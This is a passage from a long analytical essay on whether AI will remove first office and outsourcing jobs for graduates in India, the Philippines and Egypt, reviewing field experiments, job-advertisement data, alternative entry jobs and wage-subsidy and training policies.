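Exported office work shares the features that let factories grow quickly. It lacks the one that let them employ millions of former farm workers.

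### What the jobs changed in Indian villages

Outsourcing jobs can change the lives of people who never hold one. The best evidence comes from an experiment near Delhi that Jensen (2012) describes in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*. He listed villages 50 to 150 kilometres from the city, too far for recruiters to visit, and randomly chose 80 to receive recruiters and 80 to receive none. In a 2003 survey of 20 households per village, nobody worked in outsourcing.

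Eight experienced recruiters then visited the chosen villages. In sessions of four to six hours they explained what the jobs paid and which firms were hiring, tested the women's English and held practice interviews. They came back in each of the next two winters and stayed available by phone. They helped only women. Starting pay was 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month (about $110 to $220 at the time), which was twice what people with similar schooling earned elsewhere. The table compares the two groups of villages in 2006.

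| | Villages without recruiters | Villages with recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 24 working in outsourcing | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Women aged 18 to 24 in any paid work outside the home | 21% | 23% |
| Women aged 18 to 24 on a training course, such as computing or English | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Women aged 18 to 24 who were married | 71% | 66% |
| Women aged 18 to 24 who had a child | 43% | 37% |
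| Girls aged 6 to 17 in school | 76% | 81% |

Outsourcing employment rose by 4.6 percentage points, but paid employment overall rose by only 2.4, so about half of the women who got outsourcing jobs would probably have had other paid work anyway. The programme had little effect if judged only on job creation.

The last row matters more because most of these girls were too young for a call centre, so their parents were keeping them in school for jobs they might get years later. The younger girls also gained weight relative to the norm for their age, which suggests that families were feeding them better or taking more care of their health. Nothing changed for boys or men. The results also held in households where no other adult had enough schooling to qualify for these jobs, so mothers' new wages can't explain them.

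The villages in Jensen's experiment were larger and closer to a big city than most in India, and he warns against applying the results to remote areas. Only about 28% of the young women had enough schooling for the jobs, which typically required 10 or 12 years. The experiment also tested the effect of gaining jobs, not the effect of losing them. If parents keep daughters in school because of call centres, news that software now answers the phones might lead some to take them out, but nobody has tested this. Families that have come to value schooling for other reasons might keep their daughters in school anyway.

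Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?*, found a similar response without recruiters. They matched the locations and opening dates of outsourcing centres in three southern Indian states with yearly enrolment records for primary schools, leaving out Bangalore, Chennai and Hyderabad, where such centres were already common. They compared each school's enrolment before and after a centre opened nearby. Each new centre raised enrolment by about 5%.

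The enrolment gain came entirely from schools that teach in English. In the working-paper version, Oster and Millett found that each centre raised enrolment in those schools by about 13% and did not change it in schools that teach in local languages. A call centre, where fluent English matters most, raised enrolment in English-language schools by 16%.

Enrolment did not rise in the years before one of these centres opened, so companies are unlikely to have chosen places where schooling was already improving. The effect faded within a few kilometres, although educated Indians often move much further for work. Oster and Steinberg's survey evidence suggests that families didn't hear about the jobs until a centre opened nearby. A few hundred visible jobs can therefore change schooling decisions in many more households than the ones that get them.

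### White-collar bypass

The economist Dani Rodrik popularised the term "premature deindustrialisation" in 2016. In the countries that industrialised early, manufacturing's share of employment rose for generations and began to fall only once people were fairly rich. In many of today's poorer countries, the share has peaked at a lower level and at far lower incomes.

Gmyrek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to offices. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people a way into good jobs and helped bring women into employment. White-collar bypass is the risk that AI takes over a country's office jobs before there are many of them. It can happen without any dismissals, because the loss consists of office jobs that are never created. This risk differs from exposure to automation, which is lowest in low-income countries even though they have the most office jobs still to gain.

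The analogy is weakest on who loses. Factories took in people who could barely read, so a country whose factories stop growing early loses jobs that almost any farm worker could have done. Outsourcing firms look for a diploma and often good English, so the direct losers from a bypass are mostly young people whose families could afford a long education. They are a smaller and less poor group than the people clothing factories used to hire, though they may be bitterly disappointed.

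The causes also differ. Rodrik attributed much of the decline of manufacturing in poorer countries to trade, and factory work that left one poor country often went to another. Jobs handling refund calls don't move to another country when software takes them over.

A bypass could also happen faster than in textiles, where countries that came late had decades in which low wages could compete with better machines. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

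However, Rodrik described a pattern in decades of data, while white-collar bypass is still a forecast. An employment peak becomes clear only some years after it has passed. Philippine outsourcing, the clearest test so far, was still adding workers in 2025, though the industry's trade association has lowered its forecast for 2028.

### Egypt's graduates and the plan to export office work

Egypt is a harder case than India or the Philippines because it has fewer office jobs to lose today and was hoping to gain more of them. The World Bank's *More Jobs, Better Jobs* (2025) estimates that 1.3 million young Egyptians enter the labour market each year, while the economy creates about half a million jobs.

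The difference of 800,000 probably overstates the shortage. If the half million is a net figure, as changes in employment usually are, newcomers also fill the posts of people who retire. But even if 400,000 posts came free that way, 400,000 young people a year would still have no job. Most of the jobs added in the past two decades were in construction, retail and transport, which rarely require a degree.

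The Egyptian state used to employ many graduates. From the 1960s it promised a government job to people who finished university or a technical secondary school. As their numbers grew, the wait for a job grew to years, and in the 1990s the government in effect gave up the promise. According to the World Bank, the private sector now employs more than 80% of the workforce.

Egypt's government wants to create jobs partly by exporting office work. Its current strategy for the industry covers 2022 to 2026 and sets goals for both export revenue and jobs. The government launched it early in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Egypt already has an industry to build on, and the Philippine trade association names it among the rival locations that foreign clients can choose. The World Bank also lists IT and digital services among the likely sources of better jobs for Egyptians, but does not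 account for AI taking over some of that work.

The Philippines gives an idea of how much such a plan could achieve. Its outsourcing industry, one of the largest in the world, grew by 3.7% in 2025, or roughly 68,000 workers. Even if Egypt's much smaller industry added as many, it would employ only about 5% of the 1.3 million people who enter the job market each year. That would raise the number of new jobs in the country by about 14%, a large contribution from one industry but not enough to end the shortage.

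AI could also let Egypt meet an export goal while missing a jobs goal. Philippine outsourcing firms earned about $21,100 per worker in 2025, so another $1 billion of exports would have meant about 47,000 jobs. If software doubled revenue per worker, the same $1 billion would mean about 24,000. Egyptian firms probably charge less and so employ more people for each dollar they earn, but doubling their revenue per worker would also halve the jobs per dollar. Exports could therefore reach a record in a year when call centres hired fewer graduates.

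Egypt's late entry may have some advantages. Foreign clients that want to spread their risks may add a centre in Cairo even while their total number of agents falls. The AI assistant that helped new support agents catch up with experienced ones could do the same for Egyptian beginners, and better translation software might open jobs to graduates with weak English. But the same software would also open those jobs to graduates in other countries. A company setting up its first centre in 2027 also has no existing staff to protect, so it can use software for the simple calls from the first day and hire people only for the rest.

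### How exposed Egyptian jobs are

In *How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI?*, AlAzzawi and Hlasny (2026) used nationally representative surveys of workers in Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia. The Egyptian surveys, from 2018 and 2023, record occupations in great detail, so they are a better basis for estimating exposure than the figures the ILO had to borrow from similar countries. AlAzzawi and Hlasny matched the occupations to three existing indices of AI exposure, including the ILO's and the one the IMF uses.

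The main finding for Egypt is that 25% of workers in 2023 were in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace the worker. A job counts as highly exposed if its exposure score is above the median, and as having low complementarity if its complementarity score is below the median. If the two scores were unrelated, about a quarter of occupations would fall into this group anyway, so the finding does not mean that a quarter of Egyptian jobs could disappear.

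Other cut-offs produce much smaller numbers, as the estimates that AlAzzawi and Hlasny calculate or cite show.

| Measure | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| ILO estimate of jobs that AI could automate, 12 Arab countries | 2.2% |
| Egyptian jobs in the top fifth of occupations on the ILO's scores | Under 10% |
| Egyptian jobs in the top fifth of occupations on the general AI scores | 16 to 18% |
| Egyptian jobs with above-median exposure and below-median complementarity | 25% |

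The 2.2% figure is the closest to what most people mean by jobs AI could take, though it averages the Gulf states with much poorer countries. The differences between groups of workers are more reliable than any of these totals. Egyptians with higher education are much more exposed than those without it, and workers who have a contract or social insurance are far more exposed than informal workers. Allowing for complementarity lowers exposure for most occupations but raises it for clerks. The ILO estimates that AI could automate 5.3% of women's jobs and 1.6% of men's in the Arab countries, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs.

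The other Egyptian study, *Redefinition of Work in Egypt* (Dawoud, Habashy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies, looks at what employers want. The researchers used an AI model to split 28,311 online job advertisements from 2025 into tasks and assess whether AI could automate each one, giving the most weight to a job's main duties. The average score was 33, on a scale where 100 would mean that AI could do everything in the advertisement.

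| Occupation | Advertisements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 358 | 70 |
| Clerks who record numbers and stock | 393 | 58 |
| Customer services clerks | 1,277 | 44 |
| Software and other IT professionals | 2,986 | 29 |
| Teachers | 446 | 21 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 104 | 11 |

The clerk in Cairo who matches invoices against delivery notes belongs in the second row. Her score is consistent with the ILO's index, in which clerical jobs are the most exposed. Two of the other scores look too low. The researchers' rules for the model treated empathetic conversation as something AI can't automate, which lowers the score for customer service jobs, but OpenAI's voice agent already handles most issues on the company's own support line. The score for IT professionals is below the average for all advertisements, although Indian software firms have been cutting staff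 in testing and maintenance. Advertisements for experienced developers probably stress design and planning more than the work that juniors do.

The average of 33 is a poor guide to Egypt as a whole because online advertisements over-represent formal office jobs. Professionals and managers account for 71% of the sample, and only seven of the 28,311 advertisements were for skilled farm workers. In the surveys that AlAzzawi and Hlasny used, all white-collar occupations, including technicians and clerks, made up just over a third of employment. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not represent the whole labour market. The paper is also careless in places, giving 28,311 as the number of advertisements and elsewhere as the number of companies.

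### What Egyptian employers ask of beginners

Dawoud and colleagues also tabulate a larger set of advertisements, collected from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, which shows that office work is already hard to enter. Employers ask for a bachelor's degree in 95% to 98% of white-collar advertisements. Between 25% and 32% of these advertisements are for fresh graduates, but employers ask for nearly two years of experience on average even in those, so many don't meet the definition of an entry-level job.

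The share of white-collar job advertisements aimed at fresh graduates was 30% at the start of the period and 29% at the end, so there is no sign in these data that Egyptian employers had turned away from beginners by autumn 2025.

The mix of white-collar job advertisements changed between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Customer service fell from 16% to 8% of advertisements, and administration from 7.7% to 5.2%. These are the jobs AI does best, so the decline could be an early sign that AI is bypassing these workers.

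But most of the fall in customer service's share of advertisements came in the third quarter of 2024, when it dropped from 15% to 9%. In the same quarter, the share of advertisements that gave no experience level jumped from 2% to 12%, which suggests that the websites or the researchers changed how they recorded jobs. Shares can also fall when other work grows, and engineering rose from 5% to 10% of advertisements over the whole period as construction picked up. These figures are compatible with an early effect of AI, but they are weak evidence for it.

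Dawoud and colleagues warn that clerical and support jobs are often the main way into formal work for young graduates. They want Egypt to train "hybrid professionals" instead, people who know a field well and can direct AI within it. This is sensible advice for an experienced accountant, but a new graduate still needs somewhere to learn the field, and people have usually learned to judge an accountant's work by first doing the routine parts of it.

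### The size objection

Critics of the fourth premise can point out that these industries are too small for a country's development to depend on. The ILO counts 12.7 million workers in the Philippines as exposed. If they are 27.7% of the workforce, the country has about 46 million workers, and the 1.9 million in outsourcing are about 4% of them. The share is probably no higher in any other large country.

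The share is much lower in India, where the trade body NASSCOM counts nearly 6 million people in technology and outsourcing, about 1% of roughly 600 million workers. Egypt has about 30 million workers, so its outsourcing firms would need 300,000 employees to reach even 1%. With or without AI, call centres could not plausibly have employed most of a generation. Anyone who says AI is destroying these countries' development path has to explain how that path would have worked for the other 96 to 99% of workers.

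I think office jobs in these countries are too few to provide mass employment. But their share of all employment is the wrong measure of what graduates stand to lose, because most workers never had a chance of an office job. High-skill services such as finance, IT and professional work provide at most 3% of India's jobs. If most technology and outsourcing workers belong in that category, they hold about a third of those jobs. In the Philippines, outsourcing firms may hire between 322,000 and 473,000 people a year from outside the industry, if turnover is still near its 2022 level. That is equivalent to 38 to 56% of the country's roughly 850,000 new graduates a year, although many of the people hired are not new graduates.

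Office jobs matter even more to women, because they have fewer alternatives. In the third quarter of 2025, 93% of white-collar job advertisements in Egypt were open to women, compared with 23% of blue-collar advertisements. An Egyptian man who can't find office work can drive a delivery van or join a building crew, but advertisements for such jobs often exclude women. The World Bank reports that a large majority of Egyptian women are unemployed or outside the labour force.

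The industry also benefits people it doesn't employ. It earns foreign currency, about $40 billion in the Philippines in 2025 at the revenue per worker given above, and the Indian studies show that even a few jobs can keep children in school. A country could keep most of the export earnings while losing many of the jobs, but the schooling effect probably depends on families seeing people like their daughters get hired.

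In Egypt, Cairo and Giza had 83% of white-collar job advertisements in the third quarter of 2025, while Upper Egypt, the southern stretch of the Nile valley, had 1%. Remote work might have spread the jobs more widely, but the share of advertisements offering it fell from 4–6% in 2023 to less than 1%. A graduate in Sohag who wants an office job usually has to move to Cairo, and many young women must first persuade their families to let them live alone there.

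## Other first jobs and what governments can do

If office jobs for beginners become scarce, young people with diplomas will need to start somewhere else. According to the second half of the fourth premise, no alternative of similar size is available. A replacement industry would have to hire beginners in large numbers, teach them skills that other employers will pay for, and offer work that AI is not about to take over.

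### Multinationals' own offices in India

India's global capability centres, the offices that foreign companies run for themselves, are the strongest candidate because they do similar work and are growing. According to TeamLease Digital figures in TechRepublic's *India GCCs Lead AI and Cloud Hiring as IT Services Trail* (2026), they added nearly 200,000 employees, net of leavers, in the year to March 2026, while IT services firms added 110,000. *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026), by India's software trade body Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov, counts 2,117 centres with 2.36 million staff.

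India's global capability centres (GCCs) mostly hire people who already have experience. In a survey by the recruiter Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry, covered in IANS's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026), freshers make up 16% of the hiring that centres expect this financial year. At healthcare companies' centres, about 93% of the 67,000 openings projected for 2026 are for people with three to 12 years' experience, according to IANS's *India's healthcare GCCs to generate 67,000 jobs in 2026* (2026).

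It is unclear whether beginners' prospects at the centres are getting better or worse. TeamLease finds that mid-level and senior recruits rose from 60% of the centres' hiring in 2023 to more than 77% last year. Sharma's *India's Global Capability Centre hiring boom scales new peak* (2026) reports figures from the job site foundit, which finds that people with up to three years' experience make up 30% of hires and are the fastest-growing group. That group includes both beginners and people leaving their first employer.

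foundit expects the centres to hire 510,452 people in 2026. This may be optimistic, because they hired 227,991 in the first half and would need to hire 24% more in the second. If 16% of the total are freshers, the centres will provide about 80,000 first jobs. By Xpheno's estimates, fresher hiring in Indian IT fell by about 480,000 between the 2022 peak and the year to March 2025. The centres would therefore make up about a sixth of the loss, and less if Xpheno already counts them.

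The centres also rely on training that other firms pay for. In Taggd's survey, 41% of their outside recruits came from IT services firms. If those firms train fewer graduates, the centres will eventually run short of the experienced people they prefer, as industry experts warn in CNA's *India's IT industry grapples with developing future talent* (2026).

AI threatens this work too, since much of it is the same testing, accounting and support. Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026) estimates that up to 30,000 roles could go, a little over 1% of the centres' staff. *What happens when AI fulfils the promise your GCC was built on* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, describes a hypothetical 5,000-person centre that shrinks in stages to 2,200 while delivering at least four times the value. Analysts counted 5,500 to 6,000 layoffs in 2025, against 135,000 to 150,000 net new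 jobs, according to National Herald's *Indian global capability centres cut thousands of jobs amid AI-driven reset*.

### Labelling data for AI

AI also creates work for people without experience. Data workers help train models by labelling images, transcribing recordings and rating chatbots' answers. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Pidoux and Tighanimine found such work in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The 17 major firms involved serve mainly North American and European clients and employ people on short contracts.

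*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed several hundred Egyptians who find tasks on international platforms. They resemble the graduates who queue for office jobs, as 74% are aged 18 to 34 and 70% have at least a bachelor's degree. On average, they earn $59 a month from the platforms, less than half the minimum wage of $147.

Short, irregular hours are a bigger problem than the hourly rate. At $1.22, the rate is slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01, and forty hours a week would bring in about $210 a month. But the average respondent works only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Nearly half have another job, and tasks arrive irregularly. The average also overstates the typical worker's earnings, since nearly half earned less than $30 in the previous month. One respondent said an intermediary held payments for 39 days.

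Longer hours don't necessarily bring decent pay. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a survey of 134 data workers in Kenya, about half of whom worked 40 to 60 hours a week. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day, and those who saw more of it didn't earn more. The researchers recruited respondents through a workers' collective, which may attract people with grievances, so the survey is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are.

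The work adds little to a beginner's work record. More than half of the Kenyans had been doing it for four to six years, which suggests that it seldom leads to other work. In Egypt, some workers believe hiding their qualifications helps them get tasks. One asked, "Should I let go of my engineering degree and not mention it?"

AI can also do simple labelling. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that the chatbot classified texts more accurately than workers on an online platform, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Labelling that needs a doctor's or a programmer's judgement should last longer as human work, but it doesn't suit beginners.

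Better jobs in the AI industry are fewer. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapt existing AI for other businesses. That work could suit a good graduate, but start-ups are usually small, and job advertisements requiring AI skills are mostly for developers and analysts. In the first half of 2025, these advertisements were more than five times as common in high-income countries as in middle-income countries.

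### Factories, hotels and care work

Most governments still want factories, although factory employment now peaks early in many poorer countries. According to an essay from the Center for Global Development, AI is further reducing the number of workers factories need, but Vietnam, Bangladesh and parts of East Africa may have another generation of factory growth.

The AI boom creates some factory work. Goods such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025, and the World Bank attributes about a third of these exports to low- and middle-income countries. The leading exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, so India, the Philippines and Egypt would have to catch up. Production lines take beginners and teach useful habits, but graduates with accounting degrees have usually studied to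 avoid this kind of work.

Outlook Money's *73 per cent employers plan to hire freshers in H1 2026* (2026) reports a TeamLease EdTech survey of 1,051 Indian employers, in which retailers, start-ups and manufacturers led the demand for new graduates. The 73% is a share of employers, so a shop that plans to hire one graduate counts as much as a software firm that plans to hire 20,000.

The Philippine Statistics Authority counted about 6.2 million people in tourism industries in 2023, more than three times the outsourcing (IT-BPM) workforce, although its definition includes much transport and catering for local customers. Hotels and restaurants hire people without experience, and receptionists learn the same English and patience as call centre workers. AI can take over bookings and enquiries but not cooking, cleaning or carrying bags. Tourism also provides jobs in Luxor and Aswan in Upper Egypt,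 where there are almost no office vacancies. The drawbacks are seasonal work, modest pay and demand that collapses after a war or an epidemic.

Care work is well protected from AI, because the patient needs someone in the room. Rich countries with ageing populations want more carers, but their entry rules determine how many can come. The Center for Global Development compares two schemes. Japan has admitted nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam since 2008, but only a few thousand in total. They must pass licensing exams in Japanese, and about 7% of nurse candidates have. Germany lowered its language thresholds for occupations with shortages and let migrants get their qualifications recognised later. It issued around 200,000 work visas to skilled workers of all kinds in the first year.

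A business graduate in Manila can't quickly switch to nursing, which takes years of study. Care work can offer a career to young people who haven't yet chosen a degree, but it does little for those who have already finished one.

### Small firms with foreign clients

AI could also help small firms sell abroad on their own. A Cairo bookkeeper with weak English could use a translation tool to write to clients in Leeds, and software to learn British invoicing rules. The World Trade Organization, cited by the World Bank, estimates that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37% by 2040, partly by lowering language barriers. Cross-border digital services have grown rapidly, but nobody has yet shown that AI is the cause.

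A bookkeeper who uses AI software to win foreign clients creates first jobs only if she hires beginners. With ten such clients she might once have hired two clerks, but the same software can also type the invoices. If she does hire a beginner, he will get closer attention than he would in a training class of 500 recruits, though he may learn from someone less expert.

None of these alternatives now hires as many educated beginners as outsourcing and software services have. Tourism comes closest in size but offers few jobs that use a degree, while the capability centres offer such jobs but too few for beginners. Together, the alternatives could make up for part of a gradual decline in outsourcing and software hiring, but a sudden decline would push many graduates into whatever work they could find.

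### When informal work takes up the slack

In poorer countries that usually means informal work, so higher employment is not always good news. Ashoka University's *India's Jobs in Transition* points out that employment can rise because distress drives people into unproductive self-employment.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could cause such a shift. The model has two sectors. Formal firms use machines, workers and imported AI, and sell goods that compete on world markets. Informal businesses use only labour and sell locally. Workers move freely between the two, so both pay the same wage. The researchers set the model's numbers to fit a typical Latin American economy, in which half of all workers are informal.

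The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, written σ. It measures how far firms change the mix when relative prices change:

AI per worker (new ÷ old) = (old relative price of AI ÷ new relative price)^σ

If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, AI per worker rises by about 17% when σ is 1.5 and by about 9% when σ is 0.8. AI tends to replace workers in the first case, while in the second, firms need people to use the extra AI, so they want more of both.

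Informal work then absorbs the people whom formal firms no longer need, at a falling return. The model's condition for this is:

wage = price of informal goods × γ × A × (informal workers)^(γ − 1)

A is productivity, and γ, set at 0.65, determines how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls as the workforce grows. For example, each kiosk on a street sells less when there are ten than when there are five. If the informal workforce grows by 10% and prices don't change, the value of what one more worker produces falls by about 3%.

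Cheaper AI also lowers formal firms' costs, so they expand, invest and hire, which offsets some of the replacement. In the main version of the model, formal employment falls only if σ is above about 1.35. If customers switch easily from informal to formal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88. The table shows the effect of a 1% fall in the price of AI, added up over five years. The figures are in thousandths, so the changes are tiny, and only their signs and relative sizes are informative.

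| | AI replaces workers (σ = 1.5) | AI complements workers (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Informal employment rises in both cases, but it rises more when AI helps formal workers, because richer customers buy more haircuts and street food. A growing informal sector is therefore evidence that AI is destroying formal jobs only if formal employment is shrinking at the same time.

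The most important assumption for young graduates is that there is a single wage. In the model, a former call-centre agent who opens a kiosk earns as much as before and finds work at once, so nobody is unemployed or queues for a formal job. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one representative household can't show which workers gain and lose. The model also has no age groups, so it can't separate a fall in the hiring of beginners from a general fall in formal employment.

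The value of σ is also unknown. The researchers found no direct estimate for AI in Latin America, so they used indirect evidence to explore a range from 0.8 to 1.6. Because that range includes the threshold, the model shows how cheaper AI could push people into informal work, but not whether it will. σ is probably higher for call centres than for hospitals. If so, cheaper AI could push people into informal work from some sectors of a country but not from others.

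### Making beginners cheaper to hire

Governments can help a beginner mainly by lowering her cost to an employer, improving her skills, or supporting her while she has no job. In the invented hiring example, a subsidy of $2,600 would make the junior worth hiring again after AI took over part of her routine work, and so would a course that raised the value of her first-year output by that amount. The subsidy stops helping when it ends, unless she has learned enough by then to be worth her full wage.

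*Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?* (Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in Jordan that gave vouchers to randomly chosen women who had just left community college. Each voucher paid the woman's employer the minimum wage, about $210 a month, for up to six months. Employment rose by about 38 percentage points while the vouchers were valid. Four months after they expired, the average effect was small and statistically insignificant. The gains lasted longer outside the capital, but the researchers thought they came largely at the expense of other job seekers.

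A fully used voucher cost about $1,260, and the programme produced a lot of temporary work but little else. The result still matters for the argument about first jobs because these women were educated, young and inexperienced. If a few months' experience were enough to get them another job, far more of them should have stayed in work.

*Labor Drops* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2019) found much the same from the employers' side. Small firms in Sri Lanka took on more workers while they received a subsidy, but after it ended their staff, sales and profits were no higher than those of unsubsidised firms. South Africa is an exception. *Wage Subsidies and Youth Employment in South Africa* (Levinsohn, Rankin and colleagues, 2014) found that young people with a voucher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a wage job a year later, and the effect continued after the voucher expired.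 Few employers claimed the subsidy, so the voucher probably worked by changing how its holders looked for jobs.

Apprenticeship subsidies require the employer to teach. Crépon and Premand (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Subsidized Dual Apprenticeships*, studied a programme in Côte d'Ivoire that combined work in a small firm with classes. They randomised both the young people and the firms, so they could see whether subsidised apprentices displaced others. Firms took on fewer of their usual apprentices, but the total number of apprentices still rose. Four years later, the young people who had been offered places earned about 15% more than those who had not.

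*The Apprenticeship-to-Work Transition* (Hardy, Mbiti and colleagues, 2019) reports less encouraging results from Ghana. Apprenticeships there moved young people out of wage jobs and into self-employment, and in the short run their profits did not make up for the lost wages. Apprentices did better if their trainers were more experienced or ran more profitable businesses. Most of these trades, such as sewing and carpentry, have little to do with office work, and managers in an insurer's back office may be less patient with a trainee than a workshop owner is.

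### Making beginners more productive

Training is the most popular remedy, but its results are disappointing on average. In *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, McKenzie (2017) reviewed trials and found that vocational training raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points, or two to three extra jobs for every 100 people offered a course. If a course costs $1,000 a person, each extra job costs about $43,000.

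Some programmes do better than the average. *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared two policies in Uganda over four years with 1,700 young workers and 1,500 firms. Some workers received six months of vocational training in trades such as plumbing, hairdressing and motor mechanics, at a cost of about $470 each. The researchers paid firms to train others on the job.

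| Uganda, compared with workers offered neither | Vocational training | Subsidised training in a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +21% | +14% |
| Earnings | +34% | +20% |

Both groups learned, but more of what the firm-trained group learned was useful only to that firm. The vocational trainees had certificates and skills that other employers recognised, so they received more job offers and moved up faster. Such skills matter more than usual to someone who loses her job to AI, provided that AI cannot also do the work in her new trade. The trainees were disadvantaged youths with modest schooling, and an unemployed graduate in Cairo might not want to take a plumbing course.

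*The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the largest trials of this kind, run in Turkey. The training had an average effect on employment close to zero. It slightly improved the quality of people's jobs in the first year, but administrative records showed that these gains had disappeared after three years. In *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (2024), Carranza and McKenzie still find that typical effects are small, and see more promise in intensive programmes with close links to employers.

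On-the-job training can be very profitable for firms. In *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training* (2023), Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham randomly chose garment workers in Bangalore for lessons in communication, time management and similar skills. Trained workers became 13.5% more productive, while their pay hardly rose. Within months, the firm had earned back several times what it spent on the training. So employers sometimes neglect training that would benefit them, and governments may find it cheaper to tell managers about the returns than to subsidize the training.

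The closest trial to an AI-skills programme for outsourcing took place in Nigeria. Croke, Goldstein and Holla (2017), in *Can Job Training Decrease Women's Self-Defeating Biases?*, studied a computing and office-skills course for university graduates. Two years later, graduates offered the course were 26% more likely to work in information technology and related services. Steering graduates into an industry helps them only while it is hiring. Courses on prompting chatbots could become outdated even faster than typing courses.

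Broadband makes both workers and firms more productive. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) found that after undersea internet cables arrived, employment rates rose by between about 3% and 13%, depending on the dataset, in places that gained fast connections compared with places that did not. The gains came partly from new firms and more exports, and there was little sign that jobs had simply moved from unconnected areas. But these cables arrived before generative AI, and a connection now exposes local office workers to competition from software as well as linking them to customers who might hire them.

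### Supporting people without work

Unemployment insurance would not help most of these people. It usually covers workers who lose a formal job, and a graduate who has never had one has paid no contributions. Montes-Rojas and colleagues similarly point out that such schemes miss people displaced into informal work.

The Center for Global Development essay proposes separating health cover, pensions and unemployment support from formal jobs and paying for them out of general taxes. When employers must pay for benefits, hiring someone formally costs more, so they hire off the books or not at all. Tax-funded benefits would support people without work and also make it a little cheaper to hire beginners formally. Brazil's cash transfer programme, Bolsa Família, already reaches informal families on a large scale. The essay predicts resistance from public-sector unions, workers who have paid contributions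 for years and the agencies that run the present schemes.

*Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) pooled seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic fall in work, despite the common objection that people who receive money will stop looking for it. However, the recipients were poor families, not graduates whose parents could support them. A monthly payment might let a graduate wait longer for an office job, which would be worth paying for if the job exists but wasteful if AI has already replaced it.

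### What India, the Philippines and Egypt have begun

India has the largest programme to make workers cheaper to employ. For jobs created between August 2025 and July 2027, the government pays employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional worker for two years, or four in manufacturing. First-time employees receive up to 15,000 rupees. The budget is about 994 billion rupees for a target of 35 million jobs, or roughly $300 a job.

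At a fresher's salary of 400,000 rupees a year, the subsidy of 3,000 a month covers about 9% of pay, whereas Jordan's voucher covered the whole minimum wage. Employers must also increase their total staff to qualify. This stops them from claiming money for replacing one worker with another, but a software firm with a shrinking workforce gets nothing for the graduates it hires.

Few offers in the first round of India's internship scheme led to a placement. The scheme gives people aged 21 to 24 a year in a large company, with a stipend of 5,000 rupees a month (about $53), and the government hopes to place 10 million in five years. In the first round, which began in late 2024, companies made about 82,000 offers. Candidates accepted about 28,000, and only about 8,700 people started. Officials cited the distance from home and the length of the placement as reasons. The stipend is also low for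 anyone who has to rent a room in another city.

Other Indian plans are at an earlier stage. The government's Economic Survey proposed an AI Economic Council and warned of jobless growth, according to NDTV's *Techie Jobs At Risk*. India's Press Information Bureau describes a separate proposal for a standing committee to find services that can create growth and jobs.

The Philippines has concentrated on workplace training. A law signed in November 2024 merged its apprenticeship and similar schemes into one system in which companies do much of the teaching. The evidence supports linking training to employers, but the system needs companies with vacancies, and a call centre that has stopped hiring from outside has little reason to take trainees.

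Egypt's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to train 30,000 AI specialists. About 6.5 million young Egyptians will enter the labour market over five years, so the target covers fewer than one in 200 of them. Egypt's digital skills courses reach many more people, but enrolment figures don't show how many graduates found work because of the courses. To find out, the government could allocate places by lottery whenever a course has too many applicants and, two years later, compare the social insurance records of applicants who got a place with those of applicants who didn't.

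## Educated joblessness and political unrest

Even if AI took away many first office jobs and nothing replaced them, the argument would still depend on its fifth premise, that educated young people without prospects destabilise politics. The 2011 uprisings that brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt make this easy to believe, but "destabilise" can mean several different things.

In a protest, people gather to make public demands, and joining may take only an afternoon. In a riot, part of a crowd destroys property or attacks people. A government can fall through an election, a resignation or a coup. Civil war requires armed organisations with money and weapons, and people who join them may lose years or their lives. Emigration can be an alternative to all of these, since graduates who move abroad, for example to Dubai, no longer protest at home.

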